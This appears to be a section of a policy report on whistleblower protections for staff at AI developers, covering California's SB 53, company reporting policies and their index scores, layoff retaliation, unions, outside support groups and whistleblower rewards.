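Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a California Assembly analysis. Employers have serious grounds to worry that broader protection would encourage leaks and shield people they have good reason to dismiss.

A warning about an unreleased model might reveal how the company built it, or how to misuse it. If the law protected staff who took such warnings to anyone they liked, a researcher moving to a rival could call her leak a safety concern. SB 53 addresses this by protecting only warnings to certain recipients. The state must also keep employees' reports out of public records, and officials must consider trade secrets before they pass a report on. US trade-secret law already gives similar protection to people who confidentially tell the government about a suspected legal violation.

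However, this solution excludes the outside experts who could tell the engineer whether her three odd runs matter. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators, bound by confidentiality, to the list of people who may hear a warning. That would let her check her evidence without giving her permission to publish it.

The worry about poor performers is most serious during layoffs. An employee who expects to lose her job could report a doubtful concern so that laying her off would look like retaliation. A manager who must cut three people from a team of twelve might then spare two who have filed reports, which would raise the other ten people's risk from 25% to 30%. Those ten would then have a reason to find something to report too.

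Courts can reject reports that nobody could reasonably have believed, and a company with good records can show that it would have laid the person off anyway. But the standard of proof is high enough that a cautious manager may keep a weak employee rather than risk having to meet it in court. A lower standard would allow more retaliatory layoffs, so lawmakers have to decide which outcome is worse.

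Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research that found the public policy exception had no effect on employment, productivity or the creation of new workplaces. This is some evidence that the exception doesn't force firms to keep many bad workers, since that should have lowered productivity. But the research is mostly about ordinary firms, where few people file whistleblower claims. An AI developer with hundreds of safety staff, whose job is to find problems, might see many more claims.

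From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees have made to the state. The summary won't include concerns that staff raised only with their managers.

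## Whether company channels, unions and outside support keep concerns coming

SB 53 protects the engineer's email about her three odd test runs only if she had good reason to fear a catastrophe. Her employer may have promised to protect any honest concern. She could also turn to a union, a lawyer or an outside expert. Most of these arrangements try to reduce the fear of speaking up. Fewer leave a worker better off if she loses her job, and very few replace testers and reviewers who are already gone.

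### What five developers promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic would be the next large developer to do so. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points. The institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The details for Google DeepMind and xAI come from their answers in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), and the earlier scores come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

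| Company | Is the policy public? | Covers former staff? | Protects reports to outside AI safety bodies? | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | Yes | Yes | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Only a code of conduct | Yes, through fewer channels | Yes | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Only in the EU | No | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Only a summary | Yes | None found | 2.2 | 4.7 |
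| xAI | No | Not stated | None found | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All five ban retaliation and accept anonymous reports, though xAI did not name any specific act it counts as retaliation. The scores are rough because the institute relied partly on what companies told it and gave zero wherever it found no information. Meta answered the survey in 2026 but not in 2025, so its higher score may reflect its answers more than a better policy.

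OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers far more than SB 53 does. Staff can report any good-faith concern that a model might harm someone, including concerns about gaps in pre-launch checks. They need only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention, so the engineer with three odd runs is covered. The policy also applies to contractors, including the self-employed rater whom SB 53 leaves out.

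But OpenAI promises less about what happens after someone reports a concern. For misconduct such as fraud or harassment, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for AI safety concerns. Its compliance team reviews these with experts and may pass them to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people have already made the decision. An engineer who reports a safety concern nine days before a release has no assurance that anyone will read it before then.

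OpenAI's policy also protects reports to government authorities but not to outside evaluators, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. About three months before OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both dealt with outside AI safety bodies, the institute gave the company zero for protecting reports to such bodies. Anthropic and Google each scored 10. AIWI reads Anthropic's policy as letting outside evaluators use its reporting channel too, which would help if the company had lost some of its own reviewers.

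In February 2026, Anthropic also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach its safety framework. This suits employees with ambiguous evidence, because asking a question commits them to less than filing a report.

Anonymity reduces fear only if people trust it. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites a survey in which 59% of employees thought their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. Only the engineer and the colleague who blames the testing software have seen the odd runs, so her release manager could easily guess who had written an anonymous report.

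Company promises are also hard to enforce. AIWI explains that internal policies don't usually create legal rights, because employment contracts at American technology companies typically preserve at-will employment. It also cites research finding that more than nine in ten workers who bring federal whistleblower claims over corporate retaliation had raised their concerns internally. That figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people try their employer first. *Call on AI companies* reports that three-quarters of the people who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had gone to their employer first.

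### When the person who reported loses her job

OpenAI's policy doesn't mention layoffs. Its definition of retaliation includes dismissal and demotion but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who must cut three people from a team of twelve could give a critic a low score and describe this as performance management.

The timing of OpenAI's checks wouldn't help much either. In misconduct cases such as harassment, the company may contact some people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether they have suffered retaliation. A layoff two months after the case closed would come after that check. None of the five companies scored any points for monitoring retaliation for a full year.

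A laid-off engineer may be freer to speak than before, but outside the EU, OpenAI's policy no longer covers her. The company could still harm her by giving her a bad reference or excluding her from its share sales.

A layoff can complicate a retaliation claim, as a British case shows. Victoria Woodall, a senior Google sales employee, told a London tribunal that the company had made her redundant because she reported a manager's behaviour towards clients. Google had dismissed the manager for gross misconduct but said Woodall's redundancy was part of a normal restructuring. The judge rejected all three of her claims. The judge may have been right, since a justified complaint doesn't prove that a later redundancy was retaliation.

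Before confirming a layoff, a company's compliance staff could check for this by counting how many people on the list had recently raised concerns. If 20 people had raised concerns and the company was cutting a tenth of its staff at random, five or more of the 20 would be on the list only about 4% of the time. The check would miss anonymous reporters, and compliance staff would have to keep the names of the others from managers. None of the institute's 29 points covers a check like this.

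Staff who leave may also have agreed not to criticise their employer. Anthropic told the institute that its agreements contain no restrictions that could deter people from disclosing AI risks, while OpenAI and Google said that theirs limit only public disclosure. Meta has enforced the non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, signed when she left. After she published a critical memoir, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops her from promoting it, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

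### Whether promises reassure people

The American Accounting Association's *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests* describes an experiment by James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault, which found that emphasizing protections against retaliation discouraged whistleblowing. Companies ban retaliation partly because they expect the ban to encourage staff to report.

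The participants were 68 graduate auditing students with an average of about a year's work experience as auditors. They read about an auditor who discovers that the partner supervising a project has clearly broken professional rules, then rated from 1 to 9 how likely the auditor was to report this through the firm's hotline.

Half of them read only that the hotline was for unethical, illegal or improper conduct and that all responses were anonymous. The other half also read that nobody who made a report would face threats, harassment, loss of job or promotion, or any other retaliation, and that anyone who did should report it to their direct supervisor or human resources. The average rating was 5.97 without this assurance and 5.09 with it.

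Wainberg and Perreault think a vivid list of punishments makes people imagine suffering them. They found that students who had read the assurance thought reporting was about 25% riskier for the auditor's chances of promotion. (The association's summary gives the two averages, 4.97 and 6.18, for the opposite groups, probably by mistake, since that contradicts the reported result.) The auditor's job security made no significant difference, although Wainberg and Perreault acknowledge that people so new to auditing may have found job security hard to relate to.

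This is one small experiment in which people guessed what a fictional colleague would do. Besides promising protection, the longer text told victims of retaliation to go to their direct supervisor. Because the rule-breaker in the story was a supervising partner, that advice could have alarmed readers more than the list did.

Still, the result fits poorly with how the institute scores policies. The institute gives full marks for naming specific forms of retaliation, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all received them. A detailed list helps someone who has already suffered retaliation, because the company can't easily argue that the act didn't count, but it may be less useful to someone deciding whether to speak.

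The effect is probably smaller at a company where staff already worry about retaliation. After OpenAI fired the three researchers, their colleagues would have known the risk without a policy to remind them. But another assurance might not help there either. When a research leader told OpenAI's staff that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns, the statement gave those who doubted it no new evidence.

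### Evidence that reports lead somewhere

Wainberg and Perreault suggest keeping a simple statement that the organisation forbids retaliation, and publicising cases in which someone reported a problem and came to no harm. An early draft of Heese and Leonelli's study of the US workplace safety regulator offers some support for this.

The regulator issues a press release about a violation only if the penalty exceeds a threshold, so Heese and Leonelli compared counties where a violation led to a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty was too small for one. After a press release, staff at nearby workplaces in the same industry sent the regulator about 15% more tips. The increase came mainly after releases that mentioned the regulator's whistleblower programme, and it was larger when a whistleblower had prompted the case. Inspectors then found more violations, and injuries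 fell over the next two years.

The effect faded after about six months and was small in absolute terms. The 554 press releases produced roughly 460 extra tips, though press releases cost very little.

In the reporting model, publicity of this kind encourages workers to speak up without making their jobs more secure. It raises what they expect to gain, because they have seen that reported problems get fixed. This matters at AI developers if staff have stopped objecting because they think nobody will listen, as may have happened at Google.

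An AI developer could tell its staff when an employee's concern delays a launch, if the employee agrees. It could also publish how many reports it receives and how many lead to changes, as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens do. All five developers scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, though they may have figures they don't disclose.

### Someone who can stop a release

A report achieves little unless it reaches someone with the authority and motive to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere.

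The median score for risk governance, which includes audits, board oversight and risk culture, was 20%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail something like a dedicated executive risk officer. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may listen to its staff better or worse than its framework suggests.

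Who receives a report can matter as much as whether a reporting channel exists. Meta is developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Every report would go to an internal governance group, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer, who may have approved the release in question. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. The institute recommends removing that power.

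In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight because the audits are both internal and external. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

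According to Reuters, the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, under deadlines the White House announced later. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is not yet clear whether they will require a channel for staff reports.

The safety teams are one of the few measures that address the loss of staff whose job is to object. Their value will depend on whether they can stop a release, and a company might satisfy the accord by renaming an existing team. Outside auditors could also hear staff concerns, but only if staff can talk to them without the company finding out.

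### Unions

Heese and Leonelli found that press releases led to more tips mainly in states where many workers belong to unions. This fits the injury study, in which protection from dismissal helped unionised workplaces most. Unions can also counter more than one of the ways job cuts silence workers. They can support a worker in a dispute, which reduces fear, and negotiate severance pay, which leaves her better off if she loses her job.

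American union contracts typically allow layoffs but set rules for choosing who is laid off, often by length of service. If layoffs go by seniority, a manager can't single out a critic, but recently hired safety staff would lose their jobs first.

Very few AI researchers have a contract like this. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google staff formed in January 2021, is open to employees and contractors but has no right to bargain for Google's employees as a whole. In January 2025, CNBC reported that more than 1,000 Google staff had signed a petition calling for guaranteed severance pay and for voluntary buyouts before any compulsory layoffs. Days later, Google offered buyouts to staff in the division that makes Android and Pixel phones. The petition may have influenced the offer, or Google may already have planned it. Buyouts could still lead the company's boldest critics to leave.

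Contractors have found it harder to keep their union gains. In April 2023, a team employed by Cognizant to work on YouTube Music in Texas voted 41 to 0 to join the union. Google refused to bargain, arguing that it wasn't their employer. In February 2024, Cognizant laid off the whole team when its contract with Google ended. A union can do little for workers like these if the client can let the contract expire.

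Software testers at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, have done better. In June 2025, about 300 of them approved a contract with protection against arbitrary dismissal and a formal grievance procedure. Their job is to find faults, so they resemble the engineer with three odd runs more than most union members do, although a fault in a game rarely endangers anyone.

Unions have a weaker record on refusing work. Google staff forced the company out of Project Maven in 2018 through petitions and resignations, before the Alphabet Workers Union existed. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the company's military work. US labour law protects workers who act together over their own pay and conditions, even without a union. Its protection is much less clear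 when they object to what a product might do to the public. The law also generally excludes managers, who often have the most influence over a release.

### Help from outside the company

Some outside groups try to reduce the risk of being the only person to object. Psst, a nonprofit that supports technology workers, lets people deposit information in an encrypted online "safe". If several people deposit similar concerns, its lawyers can connect them so that they can come forward together.

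This could help in cases like the earlier example, where three teams each dismissed a few odd runs. But Psst would spot the pattern only if people on each team had deposited what they knew, and someone who thinks her result is a software error has little reason to do so.

AIWI, the nonprofit behind the Coventry survey, helps insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing their identity or confidential details. The engineer could ask how often testing software produces this kind of failure without describing her company's model. After hearing the answer, she might feel confident enough to write to her release manager, or she might learn that there was nothing to report. Such advice can therefore help with the ambiguous warnings that the reporting model predicts will disappear first.

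Not every company welcomes these groups. The Information reports that one AI developer sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when it campaigned for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. After the October firings, OpenAI staff may also worry that contacting any outside group could cost them their jobs. Groups with lawyers are probably the safer choice, because a lawyer can offer confidentiality that an outside researcher can't.

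Former staff can use these groups too, so some of what laid-off reviewers know can still reach someone who might act on it. But those reviewers can't tell anyone about a model the company builds after they leave.

### Rewards and life after whistleblowing

Whistleblower awards can compensate people who lose their jobs. Under the False Claims Act, someone who sues a company for defrauding the US government can keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied the effects of three appeals-court decisions that made such lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the country before others.

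Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more lawsuits. The government spent longer investigating the average case and more cases ended in settlements, which suggests that rewards didn't attract the weak claims critics expect. The share of whistleblowers who had first raised the problem internally didn't fall, so rewards don't seem to have tempted staff to bypass their employers, which critics also expect.

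The researchers also followed what happened to up to 1,168 whistleblowers. More than a third said their employer had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. The 89 whose careers the researchers could trace through a professional networking site took about a year on average to find a new job. Of these, 52% found a job at least as good as their old one, 10% found a worse one, and 21% became self-employed. But 35% changed industry, which would be a serious loss for a safety researcher whose skills are useful at only a few companies.

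Dey and colleagues found that whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues from the same firm, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, even ten years later. These figures are approximate because the researchers estimated income from the neighbourhoods where people lived. Ordinary employees bore most of the loss, while managers lost little. The expected reward of about $140,000 more than covered ten years of the average loss.

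A reward of that size would nearly cover the $150,000 in pay that the support engineer would lose in ten months without work, but it would replace only about 1% of the loss for the researcher with $12 million in unvested shares.

Rewards also depend on the government collecting money, so an engineer who warns about a danger that breaks no law would get nothing. SB 53 offers no reward. Even if it paid 10% to 30% of the fine for a proven breach of a safety framework, the reward would be at most $300,000, because the maximum fine is $1 million.

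*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends rewards of this kind for people who report breaches of AI rules. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of them, and whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43% to 57%. The figures are ranges because the facts of some cases weren't clear.

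At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives. Money seemed to play a part in only 27% of cases, though rewards were rarely available. This fits the idea that people who warn about harm to others care a great deal about it. But the sample includes only well-known people who spoke up successfully, so it can't show how many others cared just as much and kept quiet, or whether a reward would have changed their minds.

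Half of these whistleblowers first went to someone inside their organisation, but over 80% went to outsiders on their last attempt. A company that wants to hear concerns first therefore has limited time to respond. Beri and Baker also recommend that an AI whistleblower office advise people who aren't sure whether they have enough evidence, which would give the engineer an official version of the help AIWI offers.

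They also suggest special visas for foreign whistleblowers. Many AI staff in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, and someone on the common H-1B visa usually has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Dismissal could mean moving her family to another country, and a reward paid after a long investigation would come too late to prevent that.
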